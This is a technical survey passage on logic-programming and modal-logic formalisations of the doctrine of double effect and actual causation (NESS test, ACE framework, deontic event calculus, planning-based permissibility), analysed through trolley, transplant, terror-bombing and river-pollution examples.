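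These tests cannot replace the rules for means. Pereira and Saptawijaya's test removes the harm and checks whether the good effect remains, but the 2018 tests remove only choices, and the harm in these programs is usually an automatic event such as a crash. But they could improve the test of proportion. With a barrier in front of the workmen, the crash would not have happened even if the agent had left the switch alone, so the claim that the switch prevented it fails the test of validity. A modeller could count a prevented harm as a benefit only if it passes that test. Neither paper does this. The group later turned to a different definition of causes, based on the NESS test from legal theory, which Sarmiento and colleagues implemented.

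### Gamma with the transplant as a choice

Neither 2018 paper covers the case where the modeller codes the transplant as a second action by the doctor. The results here come from applying the French article's printed rules by hand.

The death of group 1 is still a precondition of the transplant to group 8. But the causal rule requires the later event to be automatic, so the death no longer causes the transplant. In the other paper's terms, the death only enables it. No other good event follows from the deaths, so neither rule about means applies to giving Gamma.

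Gamma does not become permissible, because the same break in the chain affects the test of proportion. The 30 cures from transplants are no longer consequences of giving Gamma, which leaves 20 cures against 30 deaths:

| | Transplant automatic | Transplant as the doctor's action |
|---|---|---|
| Do the deaths count as a means? | Yes | No |
| Cures credited to giving Gamma | 50 | 20 |
| Deaths | 30 | 30 |
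| Total | 20 | −10 |
| Verdict on giving Gamma | Forbidden, because of the means | Forbidden, because of proportion |

The verdict is the same under both codings only because of the numbers in the example. If Gamma also cured the 25 patients with variant g4, it would directly cure 45 people and kill 30, a total of +15 before any transplants. Double effect would still forbid the drug if the transplant were coded as automatic, because the deaths would lead to cures, but would permit it if the transplant were coded as an action, even though the patients, the drug and the operations would be the same.

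The second verdict is defensible if the doctor gives the drug for its direct cures and only afterwards thinks of using the organs, because that doctor has not used anyone's death as a means. A doctor who planned the transplants from the start has, but the program treats the two doctors identically. The program includes the plan only when the transplant is coded as an automatic effect of the drug rather than as an action.

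The label also changes how the program treats respect for the dead. If the transplant is automatic, violating this value only lowers Gamma's total. If it is an action, the first condition of double effect applies, and cutting into the dead counts as bad in itself, so the program forbids the transplants however many people they would cure.

The 2017 framework did not have this problem, because its rules let a fluent cause any event that depended on it, including an action. Under those rules, the deaths would count as a means with either coding. Berreby and colleagues justify the newer restriction by pointing to other people's choices, but it also stops an agent's earlier actions from counting as causes of their own later choices, where that justification does not apply.

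### Terror bombing with a government that decides

Terror bombing has the same structure, except that someone else makes the second choice. The bomber kills civilians so that the enemy government will surrender. Pereira and Saptawijaya's program did not represent the government's decision. In the program, the deaths terrorised the enemy and the war ended, which corresponds to coding the surrender as automatic. A modeller who follows the reasoning in the 2018 papers should code it as an action, since governments choose whether to surrender.

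Suppose that each raid kills 100 civilians and that a surrender restores the safety of 1,000 people. A tactical bomber destroys an arms factory, and the loss of the factory leads the government to surrender. The terror bomber relies on the civilian deaths. If the modeller writes the deaths and the destruction of the factory as separate events, the French article's rules give these verdicts (again worked out by hand):

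| | Terror bombing | Tactical bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Surrender automatic | Forbidden: the deaths are a means | Permitted: total of +900 |
| Surrender as the government's action | Forbidden: total of −100 | Forbidden: total of −100 |

The program distinguishes the two bombing cases as intended when the surrender is coded as automatic, but rejects both raids when it is coded as a choice. In the second encoding, the deaths only enable the surrender, so they are not a means to it. But the surrender is also not a consequence of either raid, so the program counts ending the war as a benefit of neither, and no good effect remains to justify the deaths.

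As with Gamma, an unrelated benefit is enough to make the program wrongly permit an action. Suppose the terror raid also destroys an automated launcher that was about to fire on a town and kill 150 people. That benefit does not depend on anyone's choice, so it counts, and the total rises to +50. The program then permits the raid, although the bomber is still killing civilians to force a surrender.

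### Letting means pass through choices

An obvious repair is to let a harm count as a means when it enables a good result as well as when it causes one. Berreby and colleagues print a rule that goes some of the way. They wrote it to express a view of complicity held by the legal philosopher John Gardner, for whom helping with somebody else's wrongdoing is a way of causing it. (Michael Moore, and H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, disagree.) With the variables spelled out, the rule is:

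```
r(S,causes,Event,T1,Result) :- r(S,enables,Event,T1,Choice),
                               r(S,causes,Choice,T2,Result),
                               event(Event), auto(Result), T1<T2.
```

If an event enables a choice and the choice causes an automatic event, then the first event causes the automatic event too. Adding this rule to the double-effect rules would catch Gamma only if the modeller wrote the patients' recovery as a separate automatic event after the operation. In the French article's description, the transplant itself ends the illness. If the transplant is coded as a choice, the good event is the choice itself, and the rule only links the first event to what comes after the choice. The same applies to a surrender that ends the war directly. Adding the rule would therefore make the verdict depend on yet another decision about how to divide up events.

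A broader rule could count a harm as a means if it causes or enables any good event, including the choice itself. This would catch Gamma and the terror bomber however the modeller divided the events, but it would also forbid far too much. If the tactical bomber's raid wounded a civilian and an ambulance crew restored her health, the wound would count as a means to her recovery because it was a precondition of the treatment, and the program would forbid the raid. The 2015 program made a similar mistake with the organ donor on the side track, but only if the modeller included a transplant that happened by itself. Under the broader rule the mistake would be routine, because people respond to most serious harms by trying to help.

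Omissions would add some stranger cases. If a death gives a grieving relative a chance for revenge and the relative decides against it, the death has enabled an omission. For causal purposes, omitting to kill someone has the effect that they are alive, the opposite of the effect of killing them. Under a right to life, that effect counts as good, so the original death would become a means to the relative's restraint.

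A narrower rule could trace effects only through the agent's own later choices. The notation in the causality paper would allow this, because it records who performs each action. Such a rule would catch the doctor who gives Gamma and then transplants the organs, but not the terror bomber, whose plan depends on a decision by the enemy. Unfortunately, the program would also forbid throwing the switch if this injured a walker on the side track and the agent then treated the injury, but permit it if the agent left the walker untreated.

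Unlike the ambulance, the surrender is something the bomber wants. A better rule would allow a means to work through people's choices but count only the results the agent aims at. The French article already has an entry for aims but uses it only in its Kantian rule. In the medical dilemma, the aims of giving a treatment include every event that ends an illness, so the transplants would qualify. With a similar entry for the surrender, the rule would cover both Gamma and the terror bomber but not the ambulance crew or the grieving relative.

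Even then, the tactical bomber's total would still be −100, because the proportionality test would not count the surrender. Letting that test follow effects through choices as well would restore the 1,000 people to the total, but it would also count every reprisal the raid made possible against the bomber. The 2018 rules were meant to limit this kind of responsibility for other people's decisions. The modeller would also have to specify each agent's goals, and only that entry would distinguish the doctor who planned the transplants from the one who thought of them later.

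## The ACE framework and the NESS test: a stricter account of causes

The trolley problem and the medical dilemma each have one agent, and each death has one obvious cause. Other harms have several causes, any of which would have been enough on its own. To handle these, the Paris group let several agents act at once and then changed its definition of a cause. *ACE modular framework for computational ethics* (Bourgne, Sarmiento and Ganascia, 2021) presented the architecture. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality in Decision Making Contexts* (Sarmiento and colleagues, 2022) introduced the new definition, and the longer article already discussed, *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, translates it into ASP.

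The practical aim is an "ethical supervisor", software that would keep artificial agents from breaking moral rules. LIP6's *Document d'autoévaluation*, a self-assessment for France's research evaluation council, adds that such a supervisor would not make the agents themselves ethical.

### Action, causality, ethics

The three layers of ACE (Action, Causality, Ethics) perform the same functions as the four modules of the 2017 framework. The ethical layer now contains the theories of both the Good and the Right. The main change is that a scenario, the list of actions and their times, can contain simultaneous actions by different agents. The 2021 paper also uses this richer action model to represent omissions.

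The general rules for each moral principle stay the same from one scenario to the next, but each principle needs some extra entries. Bourgne (2023), in *Éthique et causalité*, a conference talk, gives examples:

| Principle | What the modeller adds to the description of events |
|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | A number for the utility of each consequence |
| Code of conduct | The rules of the code |
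| Double effect | Which events are good and which are bad |
| Kant's ban on using people merely as means | Which individuals each event affects |

The double-effect entry covers only the condition on means, and a test of proportion would also need weights. A single label of good or bad is also often not enough. LIP6's proposal for a doctoral project gives the example of lying to one person to save another, which is bad for honesty towards the first and good for the life of the second. The modeller therefore has to state in what respect an event is good or bad, and for whom. None of the double-effect entries records what the agent wants, and Bourgne listed intention as future work.

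### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

Lawyers often use a "but for" test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have occurred without the act. Pereira and Saptawijaya's test for means works the same way, but removes the harm instead of the act.

Bourgne gives an example in which this test fails. Three factories each dump 60 litres of waste into a river, which becomes toxic above 100 litres. If any one factory had dumped nothing, the other two would still have dumped 120 litres. By this test, then, no factory caused the river to become toxic, although nothing but their waste went into it. This is overdetermination, in which something other than the act would also have been enough to produce the result.

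Richard Wright, a scholar of tort law, proposed a different test in 1985, called NESS for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result but would not have been sufficient without it. In the river example, any two factories are sufficient, but one alone is not. Each factory is a necessary element of such a pair, so all three are causes.

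In Wright's account of liability, a court first asks whether somebody's conduct was wrongful, for example negligent. It then asks whether that conduct contributed to the injury, and finally whether other causes reduce or remove the person's liability. Wright wanted the second question, about causation, to be purely factual, with policy choices confined to the other two. Sarmiento and colleagues want machine ethics to separate causation from responsibility in the same way.

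This is also why Sarmiento and colleagues reject the Halpern–Pearl definition, the dominant one in computer science. That definition can handle the case in which Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's rock would otherwise have broken. It counts Suzy's throw as a cause because the bottle would have survived if she had not thrown and Billy's rock had still missed. But Billy's rock missed only because Suzy's had already broken the bottle, so the test relies on a situation that could not have arisen. Somebody also has to decide which facts to hold fixed, which they regard as a kind of policy choice.

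### Two factories and one lake

In the main example, a village gets its drinking water from a river that flows out of a lake. The village's water plant cannot cope if pollution in the lake reaches a certain limit. Two factories can send wastewater into the lake, one making internet-connected speakers and the other life-saving medicines, and wastewater from either would be enough to reach the limit. The medicine factory normally treats its wastewater first, but its treatment plant has broken down.

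| Event | Kind | Occurs when | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker production | Action | An agent chooses it | Jobs; speaker wastewater |
| Medicine production | Action | An agent chooses it | Medicine; medicine wastewater |
| Discharge | Automatic | There is speaker wastewater, or there is medicine wastewater and the treatment plant is broken | The lake is over the limit |
| Water failure | Automatic | The lake is over the limit | The village has no drinking water |

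Suppose both factories start at time 0. The discharge follows at time 1 and the water failure at time 2, and the village has no water at time 3. The program traces the lack of water back to the failure, and the failure back to the discharge. The discharge had two sufficient sets of conditions, one containing the speaker wastewater and the other containing the medicine wastewater and the broken treatment plant. Both factories are therefore causes, and so is whatever broke the treatment plant before the story began.

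Now suppose the speaker factory starts at time 0 and the medicine factory at time 1. The speaker factory's discharge pollutes the lake at time 1, and the water supply fails at time 2. Another discharge occurs at time 2, and the medicine factory is one of its causes. But the lake is already over the limit, so this discharge changes nothing. The definition counts only an event's *actual effects*, the listed effects that were not already true. The causal chain from the medicine factory therefore stops at the second discharge, and only the speaker factory is a cause of the harm.

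| Test | Both start at once | Speaker factory starts first |
|---|---|---|
| But for | Neither is a cause | Neither is a cause |
| NESS | Both are causes | Only the speaker factory is a cause |

(The article's code for the second version starts the medicine factory first, contrary to the text, so running it would name the medicine factory instead.)

Sarmiento and colleagues do not judge the factories, but the difference would matter for proportion. If both start at once, the good of the medicine has to outweigh the harm to the whole village. If the medicine factory starts one step later, none of that harm counts against it, however large the village. This seems reasonable, because by then its wastewater makes no difference to the water supply. But the result depends on how the modeller divides up time. The article puts a few hours between the two starts, so if each time step were a day, the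 factories would start in the same step and the medicine factory would become a cause.

Counting only actual effects also helps with a problem in the 2015 program, which treated a train's collision with a dead body as a killing because death was a listed effect of every crash. Under the new definition, a crash cannot cause the death of somebody who is already dead. But the moral rules must also use actual effects. Bourgne's sample rule for utilitarianism subtracts points whenever death is among an event's listed effects, so it would still count hitting a corpse as a killing.

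### The definition in ASP

The search for a condition's causes starts with a smallest set of facts that makes the condition true at the time in question. The direct causes are the events that made each of these facts true the last time it became true. If a direct cause is an automatic event, the search continues with the condition that triggered it. The search ends at actions and at the beginning of the story.

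Sarmiento and colleagues show why the timing matters with an electrical example based on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. A person is strapped to electrodes in a circuit with a power source and three switches in parallel. Current can flow if the power is on and at least one switch is closed. Switch 1 is closed at the start. At time 0, switch 1 opens and somebody closes switch 2. At time 1, somebody closes switch 3 and somebody else turns on the power.

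The causes of the electrocution at time 2 are closing switch 2, closing switch 3 and turning on the power. Closing switch 1 before the story began is not a cause, because that switch was open when the current flowed. An earlier definition by Batusov and Soutchanski would count it as one. Sarmiento and colleagues considered excluding the closing of switch 3, since switch 2 was already closed, but concluded that the order in which the switches were closed affects responsibility, not causation.

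With shorter names, and without the rule for causes that precede the story, the main ASP rules are:

```
direct(o(E,T),h(F,T+1))      :- initiated(E,F,T).
direct(o(E,T),h(neg(F),T+1)) :- terminated(E,F,T).
direct(C,h(F,T+1))   :- direct(C,h(F,T)), inertia(h(F,T),h(F,T+1)).
direct(C,h(Whole,T)) :- direct(C,h(Part,T)), part(h(Part,T),h(Whole,T)).
ness(C,H)            :- direct(C,H).
ness(C,H)            :- actual(C,E), ness(E,H).
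actual(C,o(E,T))     :- ness(C,h(Trigger,T)), happens(E,Trigger,T),
                        auto(E,Trigger,_).
```

Here `o(E,T)` means event E occurs at time T, and `h(F,T)` means condition F is true at time T. An event directly causes the fluents it actually starts or ends, and it remains their cause for as long as they persist. A cause of one part of a compound condition is a cause of the whole, although an alternative in an "or" condition counts only if it is true. The last two rules build longer chains, but a chain still ends at a choice, as it did in 2018, because the final rule requires the later event to be automatic.

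### What the proofs guarantee

Sarmiento and colleagues prove that these rules are sound (every cause the program derives is a cause under the mathematical definition) and complete (the program misses none). They give separate theorems for direct causes, longer chains and causes of events. The third theorem is worded to cover all events, but the rule and the proof deal only with automatic ones. None of the group's earlier programs came with such proofs, and two of them contained moral rules that could never apply. The new proofs cover only the causal rules.

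The theorems also require the modeller to write each condition as a list of alternatives with no redundant ones. Suppose the modeller wrote that a discharge occurs if there is speaker wastewater, or if there is both speaker and medicine wastewater. The second alternative is redundant, so the medicine factory is not a cause under the definition. If both factories started together, the program would still output the medicine factory as a cause.

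The theorems also do not show that the modeller has described the events correctly. In Bourgne's version of the bottle example, Suzy and Billy both throw at time 0, and each rock can hit only if the bottle is still intact. The modeller gives Suzy's hit priority over Billy's, and this priority alone makes Suzy's throw the cause. If Billy's hit had priority, his throw would be the cause. Without any priority, both rocks would hit at once and both throws would be causes. The program would be sound and complete in all three cases.

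### Kinds of overdetermination

The group has continued to work on these cases. Sarmiento, Bourgne and Ganascia (2025), in *Formalising Overdetermination in a Labelled Transition System*, give formal definitions of four kinds that lawyers and philosophers had described only in words:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Duplicative causation | Two assassins each pour a lethal dose of poison into the same drink |
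| Trumping | A collapsed bridge blocks a boat's way, and a second collapsed bridge blocks the river further on |
| Early preemption | One assassin poisons a traveller's canteen, another empties it, and the traveller dies of thirst |
| Late preemption | Two forest fires are heading for a house, and one burns it down just before the other arrives |

They found that the literature uses some of these terms inconsistently, especially trumping. Their definitions apply to any model made up of states and events, so other researchers can use them to check how a proposed definition of causation handles each kind.

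They also show that much depends on how the problem is described. Their running example replaces a firing squad with an electric chair that several people control. Late preemption arises there if the chair can electrocute only a living person, because the death then stops the second process before it can finish. A modeller could easily leave that condition out.

This work deals more with causes than with ethics. *Merging action models to non-monotonic and deontic logics in order to simulate ethical reasonings*, an outline of Sarmiento's doctoral project from SCAI, Sorbonne University's AI centre, describes plans to add obligations and permissions and to test the models on real cases from health technology, social robotics and self-driving cars. The causality papers use invented examples instead.

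### Death as a direct effect

A program without a causal layer can still connect an action to its results by listing them as direct effects. Sarmiento and colleagues object to describing the walker's death this way, and their objection applies equally to the five deaths that follow from doing nothing. If all these deaths were listed as direct effects, both options would be bad in themselves and fail the first condition of double effect, so the conditions on means and proportion would make no difference.

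They attribute this shortcut to the ONERA model and to a 2020 program by Limarga and colleagues. But the objection applies only if a program uses an act's listed effects to determine whether it is bad, as the Paris group's own programs of 2015 and 2017 do. In the ONERA model, the modeller labels the decision itself as good, neutral or bad, so throwing the switch can pass the first condition even though a death follows in a single step.

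Sarmiento and colleagues' alternative, in which automatic events produce the deaths, also suits the case of a light switch that starts a fire. Turning on a light does not usually start a fire, so the fire should be a separate event that occurs if the switch is on and the circuit is faulty. The description of the switch can then be reused in other scenarios.

This advice is sensible, but it sets no limit on which effects can be separated from the act. A modeller could describe a shooting in the same way as the lever, so that pulling the trigger only releases a bullet and the death follows automatically. Shooting somebody would then not be bad in itself either. The language allows both descriptions, so whether an act meets the first condition still depends on which effects the modeller treats as part of it.

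### From causes to means

The 2022 article gives an account of causation that double-effect reasoning could use, but it does not implement the doctrine because its code contains only the action and causal layers. Bourgne's talk gives the moral rule that would use this account. It is the same as the 2017 rule on means, which makes an action impermissible if it causes a bad event that causes a good one.

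That rule cannot yet handle the trolley problem. Bourgne's diagram of *push* has an arrow from the onlooker's death to the rescue of the five, but the program cannot derive it. The five are alive at the start and nothing changes that, so the program attributes their survival to whatever made them alive before the story began, and includes neither the switch nor the collision among the causes. Sarmiento and colleagues plan to add prevention, which the group's 2015 and 2018 programs already had. Until then, a modeller would have to write the rescue as a separate event.

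Terror bombing is easier because peace is something new that the program can trace to a cause. Take the earlier case of the terror bomber and the naval blockade, and suppose the blockade is cutting off the enemy's food. The modeller codes the surrender as automatic. It occurs if the war is still on and either the civilians are dead or the food has run out. Applying the rules by hand gives these results:

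| Situation | Deaths under a but-for test | Deaths under the NESS test |
|---|---|---|
| There is no blockade | Means | Means |
| The food runs out just as the civilians die | Side effect | Means |
| The food runs out first and the enemy surrenders | Side effect | Side effect |

If the food runs out just as the civilians die, Pereira and Saptawijaya's test permits the raid, because the war would have ended anyway. Under the NESS test, the deaths and the continuing war are together sufficient for the surrender, and the deaths are a necessary element of that set. The deaths are therefore a means, and the raid is impermissible. This answer is better because the bomber uses the deaths to end the war.

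If the food runs out first, the enemy surrenders before the deaths can influence the decision. The deaths are then not a means under either test, although the bomber's plan was the same. Double effect concerns what an agent sets out to do, but both tests depend on how events turned out.

This result also depends on the condition that the war is still on. If the modeller left it out, the enemy would surrender again at the next step, as the discharge repeats in the pollution example. The deaths would be one of the causes of this second surrender, so if the modeller had labelled every surrender as good, the program would class the deaths as a means.

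The NESS test can also be too strict. Suppose a tactical bomber destroys an arms factory, knowing that the raid will kill people who live nearby. Either the loss of the factory or the deaths would be enough to make the enemy surrender, but the bomber is relying only on the loss of the factory. A but-for test permits the raid. Under the NESS test, the deaths are a necessary element of a sufficient set, so the program classes them as a means and forbids the raid.

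A terror bomber might drop the same bombs on the same factory because the deaths will frighten the enemy into surrendering. If peace outweighs the harm, double effect permits the tactical bomber's raid and forbids the terror bomber's. The NESS test would forbid both raids, and the but-for test would permit both. No other definition of causation could distinguish them either, because the events and their causes are identical and the bombers differ only in what they are trying to achieve.

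## Two systems that state the agent's goals explicitly

When a terror bomber and a tactical bomber attack the same factory, a program can tell them apart only if its input includes their goals. Two systems state these goals explicitly. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord added operators for knowledge, duty and intention to the event calculus. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) takes the agent's goal from a planning problem, in which software looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to the goal.

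### An event calculus with duties and intentions

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their logic the deontic cognitive event calculus ("deontic" means concerned with duties). It consists of the event calculus and a set of modal operators, which attach a statement to an agent and a time:

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| K(a, t, φ) | Agent a knows at time t that φ |
| B(a, t, φ) | Agent a believes at time t that φ |
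| D(a, t, φ) | Agent a desires at time t that φ |
| I(a, t, φ) | Agent a intends at time t that φ |
| O(a, t, φ, χ) | In situation φ, agent a ought at time t to see to it that χ |

The statement φ can itself contain operators, so a formula can express what one agent knows about another agent's beliefs.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use operators because ordinary predicates can lead to contradictions. Suppose an agent knows that the owner of the knife is the killer, but does not know that Moe, who owns the knife, is the killer. If "knows" were an ordinary predicate, a program could replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and conclude that the agent does know that Moe is the killer. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord make this objection to the logic programs of the Paris group and of Pereira and Saptawijaya. But ASP would not make this substitution, because it treats different names as referring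 to different objects. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's own main definition of a means also assumes that no object has two names. The stronger argument for the operators is that the ASP programs cannot express what one agent knows about another.

For double effect, the most important rule turns duties into intentions:

```
B(a,t,φ),  B(a,t,O(a,t,φ,χ)),  O(a,t,φ,χ)   ⊢   K(a,t,I(a,t,χ))
```

The symbol ⊢ means that the formula on the right is provable from those on the left. If an agent believes it is in situation φ, and correctly believes that it ought to see to χ in that situation, it knows that it intends χ. Agents in this logic therefore always intend to do what they recognise as their duty.

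### The conditions in symbols

An action α by agent a at time t, in situation σ, must meet the conditions below. Γ stands for everything the modeller has written about the world, b for any bad effect and g for any good one. The function μ gives each fluent a value, H is the last time point considered, and γ is a threshold.

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Γ ⊬ O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a,α), t)) | Nothing in Γ proves that the action is forbidden |
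| F2 | Σ (μ of fluents α starts − μ of fluents α ends) > γ, summed over times t+1 to H | The net benefit exceeds the threshold |
| F3a | Γ ⊢ I(a, t, Holds(g, y)) for some g | The agent provably intends at least one good effect |
| F3b | Γ ⊬ I(a, t, Holds(b, y)) for every b | Nothing proves that the agent intends a bad effect |
| F4 | Γ ⊢ ¬▷(Holds(b, t₁), Holds(g, t₂)) for every b and g | No bad effect is a means to a good one |

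Further versions of F3a, F3b and F4 cover effects that consist in ending a fluent, such as preventing a death. (The article's formula for F1 has an extra negation, which would let forbidden actions through, so the table follows its wording.)

An action is permissible only if a good intention can be proved and a harmful one cannot. If the modeller leaves out a good intention, the action therefore becomes impermissible, but it can still pass if the modeller leaves out a harmful one.

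The sum in F2 counts each effect once for every time point up to H. An action that saves two people but kills one adds +1 per time point, so with a threshold of 3 it would fail if H were two steps away and pass if H were four. A later horizon therefore makes F2 easier to meet whenever the benefits outweigh the harms, although Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that it makes the doctrine stronger. Their claim is true of F3b and F4, which then cover more effects.

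### Removing the person instead of the harm

The symbol ▷ stands for "is a means to". To test whether a harm is a means to a later benefit, the program removes every formula that mentions anyone or anything involved in the harm, then checks whether the benefit disappears. (The printed formula keeps these and removes the others, again contrary to the wording.) Pereira and Saptawijaya's counterfactual test removes only the harm.

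In *push*, removing the onlooker leaves nobody to push, so the trolley kills the people on the track and the onlooker's death counts as a means. In *switch*, removing the walker leaves the side track empty, and the diversion still works. The test also deals with the problem of closeness. The onlooker's death still counts as a means if the agent claims to have needed only the impact of a heavy body on the track, because the test removes the body as well.

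However, the test wrongly treats harm to a person as a means when the plan needs that person's help but not the harm. Suppose the agent asks a signalman to throw the switch, and the signalman sprains a wrist doing it. Without the signalman nobody would throw the switch, so the program would class the sprain as a means and forbid the request. A test that removed only the injury, not the signalman, would give the right answer.

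The same thing happens whenever agents harm themselves. A lifeguard who catches a cold while rescuing a swimmer would fail F4, because the rescue cannot happen without the lifeguard. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (2019) changes the informal version of this condition to allow self-sacrifice. Under the revised version, an agent may use a harm as a means if it knows that the bad effects fall only on itself. This would excuse the lifeguard, but not the agent who asked the signalman for help.

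The verdict can also depend on whether the modeller writes two facts as one formula or as two. Suppose the modeller writes "the switch works and the walker is on the side track" as one formula. Removing the walker then also removes the information that the switch works, so the people on the main track die and the walker's death counts as a means. If the modeller writes two separate formulas, the death counts as a side effect.

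Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition "far from perfect" and give a different problem case. When someone breaks a window with a bat, the first event, hitting the window, already involves the window. The test therefore removes the window, even though it is supposed to explain how the window broke.

### The two trolley scenarios

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the conditions on two of the 19 trolley problems from a 2007 study of moral judgment by Marc Hauser and colleagues. In both, two people are on the main track, at positions 4 and 5. In *switch*, the agent can divert the trolley at position 3 towards a third person, and in *push*, the agent can push that person in front of the trolley at position 3. Each death has a value of −1, everything else is 0, and the threshold is 0.5.

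The modeller also writes that the agent ought to save the two people on the main track. The program uses this duty and the agent's knowledge of the situation to derive that the agent intends neither of them to die.

The conditions on duty and intention were checked with ShadowProver, a theorem prover that alternates between ordinary logic and the rules for the operators. Before each ordinary step it replaces every modal formula with a placeholder, so that it cannot swap names inside a statement about what somebody knows. The results were:

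| | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in the description | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| F1, F2, F3a and F3b | Met | Met |
| F4 | Met (0.49 s) | Not met (0.055 s) |

Checking F1, F3a and F3b took 0.57 seconds for both scenarios together, so the method is practical for small examples. The verdicts are weak evidence, as with the 2015 Paris program.

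### Intending a harm and using it

The push meets F3b and fails only F4. The program derives that the agent intends to save the two people, and no rule extends that intention to the death that saves them. The program therefore treats using a harm and intending it as separate failures, whereas the Paris group merged them into one rule. An agent who simply wants the victim dead can fail F3b, and one who uses the death without any recorded wish for it can fail F4.

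This separation departs from Foot's account, on which people intend their means as well as their ends. It also makes the doctrine of triple effect harder to model. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe triple effect as allowing harm as a means if the agent does not explicitly intend it, and say their system covers it "through condition C₄", their informal version of F4. Presumably a modeller gets triple effect by leaving that condition out. But F4 is the only condition the push fails, so this version of triple effect would permit pushing the onlooker, which Kamm's doctrine forbids. To forbid it, the modeller would have to add by hand that the agent intends the death. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord did not simulate Kamm's loop case, on which double and triple effect are supposed to differ.

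F4 also doesn't use the intentions that the rest of the system represents. Like the means rule in the 2015 Paris program, it forbids an action if a harm is a means to *any* good effect, so it forbids throwing the switch when the walker's organs save a stranger.

### Who writes the intention

In the trolley scenarios, the modeller writes a duty and the program derives the intention from it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would have preferred the agent to work out this duty from more basic premises, but they note that experimenters also tell human participants whom they are supposed to save.

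Changing the duty changes the verdict on *switch*, although the trolley kills and spares the same people:

- **No duty.** If the modeller deletes the duty and adds no other intention, the program cannot prove that the agent intends anything good. The action fails F3a.
- **A duty to save only one of the two.** The article adds to F3a that the net benefit must still exceed the threshold after removing the other good effects. One intended rescue against one death comes to 0, which is below 0.5, so the action fails.
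- **A duty to save both.** The net benefit is +1 per time point, and the action passes.

The second result is stricter than the usual doctrine. The rationale is that a large benefit cannot justify a harm if the agent does not care about that benefit.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that a program cannot recover an agent's intentions from its values alone. Most people would value winning a million dollars without intending to win it, because they know it is out of reach. Their method for checking another system for double effect therefore requires access to the system's intentions and to the prohibitions that apply to it. If the system only reports its intentions, those reports would have to be honest.

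Their informal doctrine has a fifth condition, that an agent who causes harm would rather not be in a situation that requires it. The 2017 double-effect article does not formalise this condition, but *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) splits it into a desire to be in a different situation and a belief that the agent would not perform the action there. The program derived the desire in about 0.8 seconds and the belief in about 8.4 seconds. Both follow from general axioms about situations and how agents ought to behave, so the condition distinguishes a reluctant agent from an eager one only if the modeller describes them differently.

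### Can an agent express the verdict?

In their 2018 French article, Berreby and colleagues praised this system for using the same rules in every situation, as their own 2015 program does. But they objected that it relies on notions of provability that its language cannot represent, so agents cannot reason explicitly about which actions double effect permits.

The objection is correct, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had already conceded it in 2017. F1 and F3b require that something is *not* provable from Γ. Because this is a statement about the logic and not a formula in it, a person or program outside the logic can check it, but an agent inside the logic cannot know or believe it. The statements being proved do belong to the language, and adding a symbol meaning "permissible" would be easy. Making that symbol work with the other operators would be hard, for example to derive that one agent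 knows that another knows that a third agent's action is permissible.

This limitation does not make the verdicts on *switch* and *push* wrong, and an external checker that approves or blocks actions needs only the verdict. It matters for an agent that has to explain its choice or predict what a law-abiding colleague will do. The Paris programs have an advantage here because "impermissible" is an ordinary conclusion that other rules can use. But they have no operator for knowledge, so they cannot express the example with three agents either.

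Relying on unprovability also creates a practical problem. First-order logic is undecidable, meaning no procedure can always determine whether a statement is provable. A prover that stops early may miss a proof that the agent intends harm, and F3b would then appear to be met. An ASP solver does not have this problem with the Paris programs, which use a finite set of names and times.

### Goals from a planning problem

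Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also sketched how to apply double effect to planning software, where the goal is already part of the input. In their sketch, one effect is a means to another if it is a precondition of an action that comes before the other effect in the plan. Suppose a care robot gives an injection that leaves a bruise, puts a plaster on the bruise, and then brings lunch. The bruise is a precondition for the plaster, which comes before lunch, so the bruise counts as a means to lunch. Lindner and colleagues criticised the sketch for ignoring that different actions can serve different parts of a goal.

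Their own planning problem consists of a set of variables, a set of actions, an initial state s₀ and a goal s⋆. A *fact* gives a variable a value, such as `men=alive`. The agent chooses some actions, and others are events that occur automatically at times the modeller fixes. A function u assigns a moral value to each fact and to each action the agent can choose.

They define a fact m as a means to a goal fact e if e is true at the end of the plan and deleting the effect m from some set of actions in the plan would make e false at the end. If an action can no longer occur after the deletion, the program skips it and continues.

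A plan is permissible under double effect if it meets five conditions, where sₙ is the final state:

1. Every action a in the plan has u(a) ≥ 0.
2. At least one goal fact has a positive value.
3. No goal fact has a negative value.
4. No fact with a negative value in sₙ is a means to a goal fact.
5. The values of all the facts in sₙ add up to more than 0.

### Pulling the lever, step by step

In *switch*, the goal is `men=alive`, and the plan is the single action `pull`. The lever starts on the right, which would send the tram towards the five men.

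| Time | Event | Lever | Tram | One man | Five men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent pulls the lever | Right, then left | Start | Alive | Alive |
| 1 | The tram advances | Left | Left track | Alive | Alive |
| 2 | The tram advances again | Left | Left track | Dead | Alive |

Pulling the lever has a value of 0, so the plan meets the first condition. The only goal fact has a value of 5, which satisfies the conditions on goals. The final total is 5 for the survivors minus 1 for the death, or 4. The death is not a means, because the five would still be alive without it. The plan is permissible.

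In *push*, the push directly changes the large man from `onBridge` to `deadOnTrack`. Deleting that effect leaves him on the bridge, and the tram kills the five. His death is therefore a means, and the plan fails condition 4. It also fails condition 1, because the modeller has given pushing a value of −1. Doing nothing would total −4, with 1 for the man on the bridge and −5 for the five. The agent has no permissible option under these conditions, as in the ONERA model.

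### Which effects to delete

The definition has to consider sets of actions because deleting an effect from one action may not show that the effect is a means. In an example from the article, the agent plans to turn on a lamp and light a candle so that an object is visible. Either light is sufficient, so the test identifies illumination as a means only if it deletes that effect from both actions.

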